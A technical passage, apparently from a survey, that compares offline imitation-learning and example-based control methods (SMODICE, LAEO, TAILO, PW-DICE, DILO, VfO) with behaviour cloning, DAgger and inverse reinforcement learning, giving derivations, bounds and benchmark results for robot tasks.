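A separate experiment used full state recordings of an expert whose body differed from the learner's. In the maze task, the discriminator used only positions, so a moving point could serve as the ant's expert. Compared with learning from an expert with the same body, SMODICE's best performance fell by 30% in the maze, 3% on an ant whose expert had shrunken front legs, and 71% on a cheetah-like robot whose expert had a torso half as long. Its average drop was 35%, compared with 49% and 69% for two baselines.

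### What the dataset has to contain

Suppose a robot has three recordings. The first goes from the start to a crossing and then to a dead end. The second goes from the start straight to another dead end. The third begins elsewhere, passes through the same crossing and reaches success. No recording leads from the start to success, but the robot can get there by following the first as far as the crossing and then the third. Bootstrapped value learning can recover this route, because the crossing gets a high value from the third recording and that value propagates back to the start along the first.

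Coverage therefore requires a chain of recorded steps, possibly from different recordings, that leads from the starting states to success. If states are continuous, two recordings rarely pass through exactly the same state, so joining them depends on the network giving similar outputs for similar states.

Ma and colleagues state slightly different assumptions. They require the dataset to contain every target state and the environment to allow some policy to reach every state. Both assumptions can hold even when the data lacks the necessary step. In the corridor, some recordings might begin in G while none goes from 1 to G. Any policy that takes that step then incurs an infinite penalty, because the step has zero probability in the dataset. Their error bound for small environments also depends on coverage. It is proportional to 1/D², where D is the share of the rarest state and action in the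 data, so halving D quadruples the bound.

### LAEO: predicting which states come later

Hatch and colleagues dispense with the reward model. Their method, learning to achieve examples offline (LAEO), trains a network f(s, a, g) for the same job as C-learning's classifier, which is to tell later states g from random ones. It learns from true and mismatched pairs alone (contrastive learning), without bootstrapping. The best possible output is

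f(s, a, g) = log( p_β(g | s, a) / ρ(g) )

where p_β(g | s, a) is the discounted share of future time that the data-collecting policy β spends in g after taking action a in s.

The success examples come in only at the next step. Under the assumption that the user visited what the dataset visits, the reward of a state is c · q(g)/ρ(g). Multiplying it by p_β(g | s, a) and summing over all states gives

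Q_β(s, a) = (c/(1−γ)) · E_q[ exp f(s, a, g) ]

The value of an action is thus the average of exp f over the success examples, times a constant. For the corridor recordings, that average is 1.10 for advancing from state 0 and 0.90 for waiting there, so the policy learns to advance. A cloning term again keeps the policy close to the recorded actions.

The values describe what happens if the robot takes one action and then behaves as it did in the recordings. LAEO therefore improves on the recorded policy only once. Suppose the recorded robot succeeded half the time after going through the right-hand door, but only a tenth of the time after going left, because it usually then took an avoidable wrong turn. LAEO favours the right-hand door, even if going left and avoiding the wrong turn would always work. Repeated improvement could lead to that better route, but it would also give errors in the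 values more chances to accumulate. Hatch and colleagues regard the single step as a form of regularisation and acknowledge that it may miss the best policy.

LAEO also cannot readily join recordings. None of the three recordings in the crossing example runs from the start to success, so with only these recordings, the network has no direct evidence that either first step leads to success.

In all but one of their experiments, Hatch and colleagues averaged f instead of exp f, which changes the objective. The average of f over the examples equals −KL(q ‖ p_β(· | s, a)) plus a constant, so maximising it favours actions whose future states cover all of the examples, as in forward KL matching. For example, with two success states, one action might make one state ten times as common in the robot's future as in the dataset and the other a tenth as common, while a second action makes both twice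 as common. The average of exp f is 5.05 for the first action and 2 for the second, so the objective they derived favours the first. The average of f is 0 for the first action and 0.69 for the second, so the version used in most of the experiments favours the second.

### How LAEO performed

The benchmark had six simulated arm tasks. Reaching a point and pushing a block each came in two versions, one with positions as input and one with camera images. The other two tasks were opening a window and closing a drawer. The recordings came from partly trained agents, which succeeded in 45% to 50% of them. The baselines were behaviour cloning, ORIL and a version of ORIL with a positive-unlabelled loss.

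LAEO did much better than the baselines on both versions of the pushing task and on opening the window. On reaching, it did about as well as the two reward-learning methods. All the methods, including cloning, closed the drawer almost every time. When only 8% to 12% of the recordings were successful, LAEO still matched or outperformed the baselines on the three tasks tested.

On the image version of pushing, LAEO did as well with one success example as with 200, while ORIL got worse as the number fell. ORIL has to train its reward classifier on the examples, whereas LAEO trains its network on the plentiful recordings and only averages over the examples afterwards. LAEO kept improving as the number of recordings rose from about 4,000 to 31,000 and then to 300,000, but ORIL levelled off. With the camera placed so that the gripper hid the block during contact, LAEO succeeded in 51.9% of attempts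 and ORIL in 33.9%.

The experiment that averaged exp f varied the drawer's position. Training used five positions, and the test added new ones between and beyond them. The baseline was a goal-reaching policy that averaged the actions it would take for each training example. LAEO did better than the baseline at the training positions and at both kinds of new position, though its success rate was lowest beyond the training range.

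Because f does not depend on the task, the same network can be reused for other tasks. Hatch and colleagues took a network trained on drawer-closing data, gave it a single example of a new outcome, and at each step searched for the action that gave the highest output. This succeeded at least some of the time on all six tasks they tried, including opening the drawer, whereas random actions never succeeded.

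None of these comparisons includes SMODICE or RCE. Hatch and colleagues write that methods like RCE had not yet been adapted to offline learning, but Ma and colleagues had already run RCE with TD3-BC the year before. These comparisons therefore show an advantage for LAEO only over methods that learn a reward.

### Recordings with gaps

SMODICE can fail if transitions are missing from the recordings. Suppose a recording should run from s₁ to s₂ to s₃ and onwards, but the transition from s₂ to s₃ is lost. In a continuous environment, s₃ probably appears nowhere else as a next state, so V(s₃) occurs in the objective only with a minus sign. Raising V(s₃) then always lowers the loss, and only the network's tendency to give similar states similar values keeps it from growing without limit.

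Yan and colleagues designed TAILO (trajectory-aware imitation learning from observations) to avoid this by not learning a value function at all. It scores each recorded action by the states that followed it in the same recording:

W(s_i, a_i) = Σ γ^j exp( α R(s_{i+j}) ), summing over j = 0, 1, 2, …

R is again the logarithm of a discriminator's density ratio, and α = 1.25 sharpens the contrast between good and bad states. After a recording ends, the method treats its last state as repeating forever, which suits tasks where the final state matters. The policy then clones the recorded actions using these weights.

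TAILO first trains a rough discriminator with a positive-unlabelled loss and ranks the recordings by their average score. It then trains the final discriminator with the lowest-scoring 80% as negatives, so fewer real successes are labelled as failures.

The discount factor has to be high enough for credit to reach the beginning of a recording. At γ = 0.998, a state 100 steps before success still receives 82% of the credit. At 0.95 it receives 0.6%, and Yan and colleagues found that TAILO was more likely to fail with values that low.

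One test used recordings of four simulated bodies with every second, third, fifth, tenth or twentieth step deleted. TAILO remained largely stable, while the value functions of SMODICE and a similar method often diverged. The four tasks with success examples used complete recordings. TAILO did slightly better than SMODICE, RCE and ORIL on three of them, and nearly every method solved the kettle task.

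TAILO is simpler but requires stricter coverage, since the dataset has to contain successful recordings or at least long segments of them. Its weights never pass between recordings, so in the crossing example both first steps lead to dead ends and get similarly low weights. TAILO also gives full credit to every action in a recording that succeeded by luck.

### Adding a distance between states

SMODICE's reward reflects how common a state is in the target distribution, but not how far the state is from the target. PW-DICE, also by Yan and colleagues, replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which is the minimum average distance that probability mass must move to turn the learner's distribution into the target. It jointly optimises the learner's occupancy and the transport plan, subject to the bookkeeping equation.

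With finitely many states, this is a linear program, which standard software can solve. For larger problems, PW-DICE adds two KL penalties. One keeps the plan spread out, and the other keeps the learner close to the recorded states and actions. The dual problem then has three unknown functions of the state. One corresponds to V, and the other two are multipliers for the constraints that the plan must start from the learner's state distribution and end at the target's. Weighted cloning again turns the solution into a policy.

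The cost of moving probability from s to s′ is

c(s, s′) = −R(s) + β ‖g(s) − g(s′)‖²

where g is a learned representation that puts states close together if the recordings lead from one to the other. (The paper prints R(s) with a plus sign, but that would make target-like states expensive and contradict its proof that SMODICE is a special case.) The first term depends only on where the learner is, so it contributes SMODICE's reward whatever the transport plan. Setting β to zero and removing the penalty on the plan gives back SMODICE.

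In principle, the distance term helps when a success example lies outside the data, because PW-DICE can still prefer recorded states from which the example seems close. How accurate these distances are depends on how well g generalises.

The experiments support the learned distance, but less directly than they could. On random environments with 20 states, PW-DICE lost less reward relative to the expert than SMODICE did. But the distance between any two different states was set to 1, which makes the Wasserstein distance equal to total variation, so the geometry had no effect. On four simulated bodies, where the distance was learned, PW-DICE matched or outperformed the baselines. Removing either term of the cost made it fail. Replacing the learned distance with cosine distance worked well as long as R(s) was kept, so the results still depend heavily on the discriminator.

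PW-DICE was also generally more robust than SMODICE when the researchers multiplied the states by a random matrix. All of these tests used recordings of expert states, so its performance with isolated success examples is untested.

### Learning from mediocre recordings

A discriminator trained on few or high-dimensional examples can overfit, and its errors carry into every later stage. *A Dual Approach to Imitation Learning from Observations with Offline Datasets* (Sikchi, Chuck and colleagues, 2024) removes the discriminator. Its method, DILO, learns a value V(s, s′) for moving from one state to the next. DILO doesn't need the expert's actions, because much of an action's effect can be seen in the next state. It uses the chi-squared divergence to compare a mixture of the learner's and the dataset's transitions with a mixture of the expert's and the dataset's. It then clones the recorded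 actions, giving more weight to those with higher V(s, s′).

The table gives scores for datasets that contained 30 expert recordings among many poorer ones. The demonstration was one more expert recording, without actions.

| Task and the rest of the data | Cloning the whole dataset | SMODICE | DILO | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, random actions | 35 | −9 | 118 | 131 |
| HalfCheetah, random actions | 2 | 4 | 52 | 89 |
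| Ant, medium-quality policy | 82 | 90 | 88 | 131 |
| Hand with hammer, cloned policy | 5 | 0 | 113 | 126 |
| Hand with hammer, human operators | 123 | 0 | 118 | 126 |

DILO performs much better when the recordings are mostly poor or the state has many dimensions, but not in every setting. With camera images, it lifted a block in 94% of attempts using a dataset from several human operators, against 40% for SMODICE. Both methods did much worse at moving a can, with DILO succeeding in 15% of attempts and SMODICE in 2%. On a real air-hockey table, DILO hit back a moving puck in nine of ten trials and SMODICE in four.

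Results are less favourable when the dataset is built differently. Bloesch, Wulfmeier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Value from Observations* that mixing expert and random recordings mainly tests whether a method can filter out the bad ones. A robot that learns from its own attempts has only recordings of middling quality, with no expert ones to find. To imitate this, they cloned policies from between 1 and 1,000 demonstrations and recorded 1,000 episodes from each policy.

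On this data, SMODICE and DILO rarely improved on the policy that made the recordings. Bloesch and colleagues suspect that the value function gets only a weak signal when good and bad attempts pass through many of the same states. Their method, VfO, is an offline method related to SQIL and uses the same rewards of 1 and 0. It learns a value for each state from the expert's and the dataset's transitions, and clones the recorded actions that led to better states than expected. A second version uses a discriminator's output as the reward. On two of the four simulated bodies, both versions came close to a method given the true rewards.

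The ranking reversed on mixtures of expert and random data, where SMODICE and DILO improved strongly and VfO did worse than plain cloning. Which method works best depends on what the logs contain. The point task on which SMODICE scored 80 is largely a filtering problem, since a quarter of its recordings go straight to the right edge.

DILO and VfO learn from pairs of consecutive expert states, which a set of separate pictures doesn't provide. A user could treat each success state as leading to itself, as Ablett and colleagues did for SQIL, but the published experiments with DILO and VfO use expert recordings.

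Bloesch and colleagues also let the robot collect data between rounds of offline training. Starting from poor recordings, they ran 20 rounds in which they trained a policy, recorded 1,000 episodes with it and used those episodes as the next dataset. VfO with the 1-and-0 rewards improved steadily on the simulated bodies and ended near the level of the method with true rewards. It also improved on two of three arm tasks.

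## Comparison with behaviour cloning and inverse reinforcement learning

Several of the offline methods end by cloning actions selected from a mixed dataset. If an expert made all the recordings, the learner can copy every action, or it can use the recordings for inverse reinforcement learning or adversarial imitation. These methods differ in what they need from the user and in how they tend to fail. The table also includes DAgger, an interactive variant of cloning. The learner acts, the expert labels each state it reached with the right action, and the learner trains on all the labels collected so far.

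| | The user supplies | The method minimises | Interaction | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | Expert states and actions | Difference in action choices, in the expert's states | None | Drifting into states missing from the recordings |
| DAgger | Expert actions in states the learner reaches | Difference in action choices, in the learner's states | Environment and expert | No expert on call, or dangerous early mistakes |
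| Inverse reinforcement learning | Expert trajectories | The expert's lead under the least favourable reward | Environment, or a model of it | Heavy computation; many rewards fit |
| Adversarial imitation | Expert trajectories, with or without actions | Divergence between occupancies | Environment | Unstable training |
| Example-based control | States where the task is complete | Shortfall in discounted success, or divergence from the examples | Environment, or recordings that cover a route | Never finding a route to success |

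Behaviour cloning needs the expert's actions, but a learner that can run its own attempts in the environment can imitate the expert without them. *Learning Equilibria from Data* (2025) notes that theory supports this kind of imitation.

### Matching actions without matching states

Write π_E for the expert's policy and q for the expert's occupancy. Behaviour cloning minimises

E_q(s)[ KL( π_E(· | s) ‖ π(· | s) ) ]

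Up to a constant, this is the average of −log π(a | s) over the recorded states and actions. The average runs over the expert's states only, so the states that the learner reaches never enter the loss. The chain rule for the KL divergence shows what is missing:

KL( q(s, a) ‖ d(s, a) ) = KL( q(s) ‖ d(s) ) + E_q(s)[ KL( π_E ‖ π ) ]

The last term is the cloning loss. A method that matches state-action occupancies under the forward KL also minimises the first term on the right, which compares the state distributions.

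If the cloning loss is zero, the learner acts as the expert does in every state the expert visits, so the state term is also zero. The two objectives differ when the learner is imperfect. Suppose an expert drives along a road, reaching a new stretch at every step. The learner picks the right action 99% of the time, and otherwise leaves the road permanently. With γ = 0.99, the cloning loss is −log 0.99, or 0.01 nats, but the learner spends only about half of its discounted time on the road, and the state term is 0.995 nats. In general, the state term can be up to γ/(1−γ) times the cloning loss, which is 99 times here, and this example reaches that limit. A small cloning loss therefore limits how far the learner's state distribution can be from the expert's, but the limit is weak when the task is long.

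Language models have the same problem, because training a model to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) is behaviour cloning of the people who wrote the text. *SequenceMatch* (Cundy and Ermon, 2023) points out that one wrong token can produce a text unlike any in the training data, where the training loss leaves the model's behaviour essentially undetermined. It instead minimises a chi-squared divergence between occupancies, and adds a backspace action that deletes the last token so that the model can return to familiar text. This improved on ordinary training in text generation and arithmetic.

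### Which difference matters

Adversarial imitation differs from behaviour cloning in two ways. It matches states as well as actions, and the usual versions minimise the reverse KL or Jensen–Shannon divergence instead of the forward KL. In *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods*, Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu tested which difference explains why adversarial imitation does better than cloning with few demonstrations. They built FAIRL, an adversarial method that minimises the forward KL, as cloning does, but between state-action occupancies, so that it also matches states.

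They compared it with behaviour cloning and with AIRL, which minimises the reverse KL divergence, on four simulated bodies. They kept only every twentieth step of the demonstrations. The table gives average returns over three training runs, with each policy taking its most likely action.

| Demonstrations | Method | HalfCheetah | Ant | Walker | Hopper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Cloning | −62 | 82 | 1,804 | 1,435 |
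| 4 | AIRL | 8,043 | 6,024 | 3,979 | 3,393 |
| 4 | FAIRL | 7,924 | 6,607 | 4,297 | 3,379 |
| 16 | Cloning | 641 | 258 | 656 | 2,543 |
| 16 | AIRL | 8,132 | 5,811 | 4,499 | 3,417 |
| 16 | FAIRL | 8,275 | 6,267 | 4,824 | 3,429 |
| 32 | Cloning | 872 | 147 | 726 | 2,253 |
| 32 | AIRL | 8,347 | 5,984 | 4,433 | 3,425 |
| 32 | FAIRL | 8,302 | 6,365 | 4,807 | 3,428 |
| 32 | DAgger | 8,418 | 6,978 | 4,874 | 3,460 |

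FAIRL with four demonstrations beats cloning with 32 on every body, so the direction of the KL can't be why cloning does worse. DAgger's results support the same conclusion. Like cloning, DAgger learns actions by supervised learning, but it trains on states the learner reaches, and it does at least as well as the adversarial methods.

Ghasemipour and colleagues call this conclusive evidence for matching states. The evidence is strong, but cloning was also the only method that never acted in the environment, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the matching objective from that of extra experience. Keeping one step in twenty also discards 95% of the state-action pairs that cloning learns from. Cloning did worse on Walker with 32 demonstrations than with four, which suggests its scores are noisy.

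The table is weak evidence about which KL is better. Ghasemipour and colleagues found that either adversarial method could outperform the other with enough tuning, and FAIRL's reward did poorly in later tests by Chirra and colleagues.

### How quickly mistakes add up

The classical analysis of cloning counts mistakes. Take a task of H steps with a total reward between 0 and R, and let ε be the chance that the learner's action differs from the expert's at a random step of an expert trajectory. Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that the learner's expected reward falls short of the expert's by at most about

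R · H · ε

The expected number of mistakes on an expert trajectory is Hε, and the policy may receive no further reward after the first one. If each step can earn a reward of up to 1, then R = H and the loss can grow with the square of the task's length. With an error rate of 1% over 100 steps, a car that cannot return to the road after a mistake loses an average of 37 of the 100 possible points, while one that can return after each mistake loses about one.

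*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) shows how this bound leads to a sample size. If the expert's policy is one of N candidates and the learner has n demonstrations, ε is of order log N / n, so the loss is of order R H log N / n. DAgger's guarantee replaces R with μ, the most reward the learner can lose through one wrong action if the expert takes over afterwards. On an ordinary road μ is about 1, but beside a cliff it can be as large as H, and DAgger's guarantee is then no better than cloning's.

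For years, researchers took this gap as a reason to prefer interactive methods. Foster and colleagues showed that much of it came from the analysis. They studied cloning with the logarithmic loss −log π(a | s), which practitioners already use, and proved that for an expert who never acts at random, with probability at least 1 − δ,

loss ≤ 8R · log(2N/δ) / n

The length of the task has disappeared. The proof has three steps:

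1. Minimising the logarithmic loss is maximum-likelihood estimation of the distribution over whole trajectories. The squared Hellinger distance between the learner's and the expert's trajectory distributions is therefore at most 2 log(N/δ)/n.
2. The chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in an attempt is at most four times that distance.
3. An attempt with no departure is as good as the expert's, and any other attempt loses at most R.

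The argument works because the learner and the expert follow the same distribution until they first disagree. The chance that they ever disagree is therefore the same whether measured on the learner's trajectories or the expert's, and switching between them adds no factor of H.

A 1% error rate is still as harmful as before, but the error rate one should expect changes. A longer demonstration gives a policy that applies the same rule at every step more training examples, and the policy's chance of making any mistake in an attempt depends on the number of demonstrations, not on their length. For a task that either succeeds or fails, R is 1. With a million candidate policies, about 1,400 demonstrations guarantee, with 95% confidence, a success rate within ten percentage points of the expert's, whether the task takes ten steps or ten thousand.

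Among other conditions, the guarantee requires the same policy at every step. The next table shows how the loss scales, up to constants and minor factors, when the reward at each step is at most 1 and the expert is deterministic.

| | Cloning with logarithmic loss | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| One policy for all steps, from N candidates | H log N / n | μH log N / n |
| A separate policy for each step, each from N candidates | H² log N / n | μH log N / n |

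DAgger keeps its advantage in the second row, but nearly all practical systems belong in the first. For the first row, Foster and colleagues prove that no method, interactive or not, can guarantee a loss that shrinks faster than H/n on every problem, even when μ = 1.

If the expert acts partly at random, the loss falls as 1/√n instead of 1/n, and a task with rewards at every step may need a number of demonstrations proportional to H². Interaction does not change this.

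The expert's policy also has to be among the candidate policies. If it isn't, the factor of H can return, depending on how one measures the mismatch. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (2025) calls the resulting error irreducible, since neither a better algorithm nor more computation can lower it.

Robots add a further difficulty because joint movements are continuous, so a learner hardly ever reproduces one exactly. *Inverse Q-Learning Done Right* (2025) cites a result that the error of offline imitation can grow exponentially with the length of the task when actions are continuous and nothing is assumed about the environment. Efficient learning is still possible if small changes in an action change its value only slightly.

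Foster and colleagues found in experiments that lengthening the task did not noticeably increase the loss for a simulated walking robot or an Atari game, after they rescaled the rewards to keep the total constant. It did increase the loss in a task of closing brackets in the right order, where longer sequences also needed a more complicated expert and so more candidate policies. Each learner had the same network architecture as its expert, so the candidates were certain to include the expert's policy.

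### Comparing the amount of expert data

Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, compared how many demonstrations cloning and adversarial imitation need. Cloning searches among candidate policies. Adversarial imitation searches among candidate rewards, and learns how the environment works from its own attempts. Let N_π and N_r be the numbers of candidates, σ² the variance of the expert's total reward, and α the shortfall that the user will accept. Up to constants and logarithmic factors, the guarantees require:

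| Expert | Environment | Cloning | Adversarial imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Either | σ² log N_π / α² | σ² log N_r / α² |
| Deterministic | Random | log N_π / α | σ² log N_r / α² |
| Deterministic | Deterministic | log N_π / α | log N_r / α |

Adversarial imitation needs less expert data if the reward is simpler than the behaviour it produces. With only one candidate reward, the problem becomes ordinary reinforcement learning and needs no demonstrations. Cloning does better in the second row because it only has to learn what the expert does in each state. An adversarial method has to estimate how often the expert visits each state, and chance events in the environment make that estimate less accurate. These are guarantees for particular algorithms, so a method may need less data in practice.

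Li, Zhou and Zhang also ran experiments with 64 demonstrations, averaged over three runs:

| | Cloning | GAIL | Their method | Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2,857 | 3,212 | 3,451 | 3,609 |
| Walker2d | 2,697 | 3,777 | 4,170 | 4,637 |
| Humanoid | 343 | 1,614 | 5,816 | 5,885 |

Cloning scores very poorly in the Humanoid row, but the cloning baseline of Papagiannis and Li scored 4,808 on a simulated humanoid with only 32 demonstrations. Differences in implementation can evidently matter as much as the choice of method.

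Interaction can also reduce what the learner has to represent. Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) note in *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* that an expert's policy may contain details that don't affect the outcome, such as how the expert chooses between equally good actions. Their algorithm, OVI, needs a network that can represent the expert's value function but not necessarily the expert's policy. At each step of the task in turn, OVI runs the learner up to that step and asks the expert what to do there. It then alternates between finding the value function under which the learner compares worst with the expert and adjusting the policy in response. Viano, Moulin and colleagues prove that no offline method can learn efficiently if it assumes only that the network can represent the expert's value function.

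The experiments compared OVI with behaviour cloning and DAgger on four simple control tasks, using experts whose networks had 64 units per layer. Cloning and DAgger worked well when the learner's network was as wide as the expert's, but got worse as it became narrower. OVI did well even with two units per layer.

They also construct a family of two-step tasks in which the learner knows the reward exactly, can act in the environment and can ask the expert for actions. They prove that the learner still needs a number of attempts proportional to the number of states, because a reward identifies the good states but not the actions that lead to them. Success examples provide at most a reward, so learning to reach success can take many attempts even if the examples identify it perfectly.

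### Inverse reinforcement learning as occupancy matching

With unrestricted rewards, as mentioned earlier, inverse reinforcement learning followed by reinforcement learning reproduces the expert's occupancy. Ho and Ermon proved more generally that the two steps together amount to regularised occupancy matching. Their derivation uses costs. With rewards instead, and leaving out the factor 1−γ, inverse reinforcement learning solves

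max over r of Σ q r − max over π of [ Σ d r + H(π) ] − ψ(r)

The sums run over states and actions. H(π) is the entropy bonus for keeping actions random, and ψ(r) is a convex penalty on rewards the user considers implausible. The solution is a reward under which the expert does as well as possible compared with the best alternative policy.

**Combine the two searches.** Moving the inner maximum to the front turns it into a minimum:

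max over r, min over π, of Σ (q − d) r − H(π) − ψ(r)

The occupancies that the dynamics allow form a convex set, −H is strictly convex in the occupancy, and the whole expression is concave in r. The expression therefore has a saddle point, and the two searches can be done in either order. Strict convexity also ensures that training a policy on the learned reward leads to the policy at the saddle point.

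**Solve for the reward.** With the policy fixed, the best the reward can do is

ψ\*(q − d) = max over r of [ Σ (q − d) r − ψ(r) ]

which is called the convex conjugate of ψ. What remains is

min over π of ψ\*(q − d) − H(π)

The reward has vanished, and the policy now minimises a measure of the mismatch between the two occupancies, minus the entropy bonus. The restriction on the reward decides which measure:

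| Allowed rewards | Mismatch |
|---|---|
| Any | Zero for equal occupancies, otherwise infinite |
| Between −½ and ½ | Total variation |
| Differing between two points by at most their distance | Wasserstein distance |
| Weighted sums of features, with squared weights adding to at most 1 | Straight-line distance between expected feature totals |

The last row is Abbeel and Ng's older feature matching method. For any f-divergence, Ghasemipour and colleagues give a penalty ψ that yields it. Choosing a divergence is thus the same as choosing which rewards the expert might plausibly have had.

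Ho and Ermon identify the learned reward with the Lagrange multipliers for the constraints d(s, a) = q(s, a). The reward rises for state-action pairs that the learner visits less often than the expert does. In a one-step problem, the policy that maximises reward plus entropy chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(r). If the expert goes left 70% of the time and right 30% of the time, the learner matches it when the reward for left exceeds the reward for right by log(0.7/0.3) ≈ 0.85.

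The duality also explains why classical inverse reinforcement learning is slow. It solves a complete reinforcement learning problem for each candidate reward function, whereas adversarial imitation alternates small updates to the policy and the reward.

When the target is a set of success examples, usually no policy satisfies the constraints, so the reward for success can grow without limit, as the reward does in f-IRL. Bounding the reward keeps the problem finite. VICE generalises inverse reinforcement learning in a different way, through its choice of event queries.

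### What an explicit reward adds

A learned reward can be used to retrain a policy if the robot or its surroundings change, as Ni and colleagues did with a disabled ant. A reward is also easier to inspect than a policy. Scoring a few hundred pictures before training could reveal, for instance, that a closed drawer with the gripper on its handle counts as almost open. Successful adversarial imitation leaves a flat discriminator, which can't be used for retraining or inspection.

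But demonstrations leave the reward ambiguous, even if they determine the policy completely. In the one-step example, rewards of 0.85 and 0 explain the expert exactly as well as 10.85 and 10. In longer tasks, the reward can vary in more ways. For any function Φ of the state, adding γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′ changes the discounted total by −Φ(s₀), because all the other terms cancel. The policy cannot influence the starting state s₀, so we cannot tell from demonstrations whether the reward includes the extra term.

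Some ambiguities about the expert's reward matter only when the reward is used in a new setting. In the corridor, an expert who always advances could be earning 1 for each step in G, or 1 for each step to the right and for staying in G. In a new corridor where G lies to the left, a robot trained on the first reward would go to G, whereas one trained on the second would go right, away from G. Allowing only rewards that depend on the state would rule out the second, but the user has to impose that restriction.

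### Drawing the target by hand

A method that matches only states can use a target distribution that doesn't come from an expert. Ghasemipour and colleagues tried this with distributions they specified themselves, using the reverse KL divergence. Unlike the exploration method of Lee and colleagues, their method needed only a sample of states from the target, and it didn't require a target that some policy could match exactly.

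A simulated point learned to trace complicated shapes with several separate parts, and a simulated arm learned to draw a sine wave on an imaginary cylinder. Another arm learned to push an object towards a goal, guided only by lines and points that a short Python script placed in space. Ghasemipour and colleagues say this result was far from what reinforcement learning achieves with the task's own reward. In a fourth experiment, they specified that a simulated robot's gripper should spread its time evenly over part of a table. The robot learned to push a block around and keep it inside that region.

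These targets contain more information than success examples do. The lines for the pushing task described where the arm should travel on the way, so the user had already worked out part of the route.

### What states alone leave out

Two policies can visit the same states equally often and still behave differently. Suppose a robot is equally likely to start at any of four positions on a ring. Whether it circles clockwise, circles anticlockwise or stands still, it has a one-in-four chance of being at each position at any given time, so matching state occupancies cannot distinguish these policies.

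Burnwal and colleagues define a state-transition occupancy, the discounted share of time in which the agent goes from s to s′. It separates all three:

| | Each position | From 0 to 1 | From 1 to 0 | From 0 to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clockwise | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Anticlockwise | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Standing still | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

The random start matters because, if the robot always started at 0, discounting would reveal its direction by giving more weight to the positions it reaches sooner. With γ = 0.9, a clockwise robot would have an occupancy of 0.26 at position 1 and 0.21 at position 3. With γ = 0.99, the figures would be 0.251 and 0.246, and a discriminator trained on a small sample would probably fail to detect the difference.

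*Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (2018) matches pairs of successive states in this way. It proves that Ho and Ermon's duality still holds if the reward depends on such pairs instead of on states and actions. The pairs can be taken from a video of an expert, even if the actions weren't recorded, but not from a collection of separate pictures. A user therefore can't use photographs of the spoon to specify that a pot should be stirred clockwise. Single states are enough if they also include the spoon's velocity.

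Matching pairs of consecutive states is stricter than matching single states, which is a drawback if the learner moves differently from the expert. A robot that needs two steps to cover the distance the expert covers in one cannot reproduce the expert's pairs, although it can spend the same share of time near each position. Burnwal and colleagues report that, for this reason, methods for experts whose dynamics differ from the learner's match the distribution of single states.

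### When each approach fits

Success examples suit a user who can recognise or set up the finished state but can't perform the task, and who doesn't mind how the robot gets there. The robot must be able to practise, or have recordings that cover a route to that state. Someone who already has full demonstrations shouldn't give these methods every state as a success example, because doing so made both RCE and VPACE perform worse.

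Adversarial imitation is a good choice when demonstrations are few or lack actions, but the learner can practise easily, as in a simulator. It is also a good choice when it matters how the task is done. Recovering a reward is worth the extra work mainly if the robot's body or surroundings will change, or if someone has to check the objective before training starts.

Cloning is strongest when the user has plenty of good demonstrations with actions and the robot can't safely experiment, for instance because it works among people or handles fragile objects. Cloning doesn't require the robot to act during training, needs no discriminator and has no learned reward for the policy to exploit. Under Foster and colleagues' conditions, no interactive method has a better general guarantee. Plain cloning also beat SMODICE and DILO on the hammering recordings that came mostly from human operators. *Physical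 AI* (2026), a survey of learning for robots, reports that learning from offline human demonstrations has solved tasks that the reinforcement learning methods in the same comparison could not.

The survey also warns that a low imitation error does not guarantee success once the robot acts on its own, because the demonstrations may not cover the states it encounters. A user who has chosen cloning may therefore benefit from recording how the expert recovers from mistakes, as well as more examples of perfect performance.
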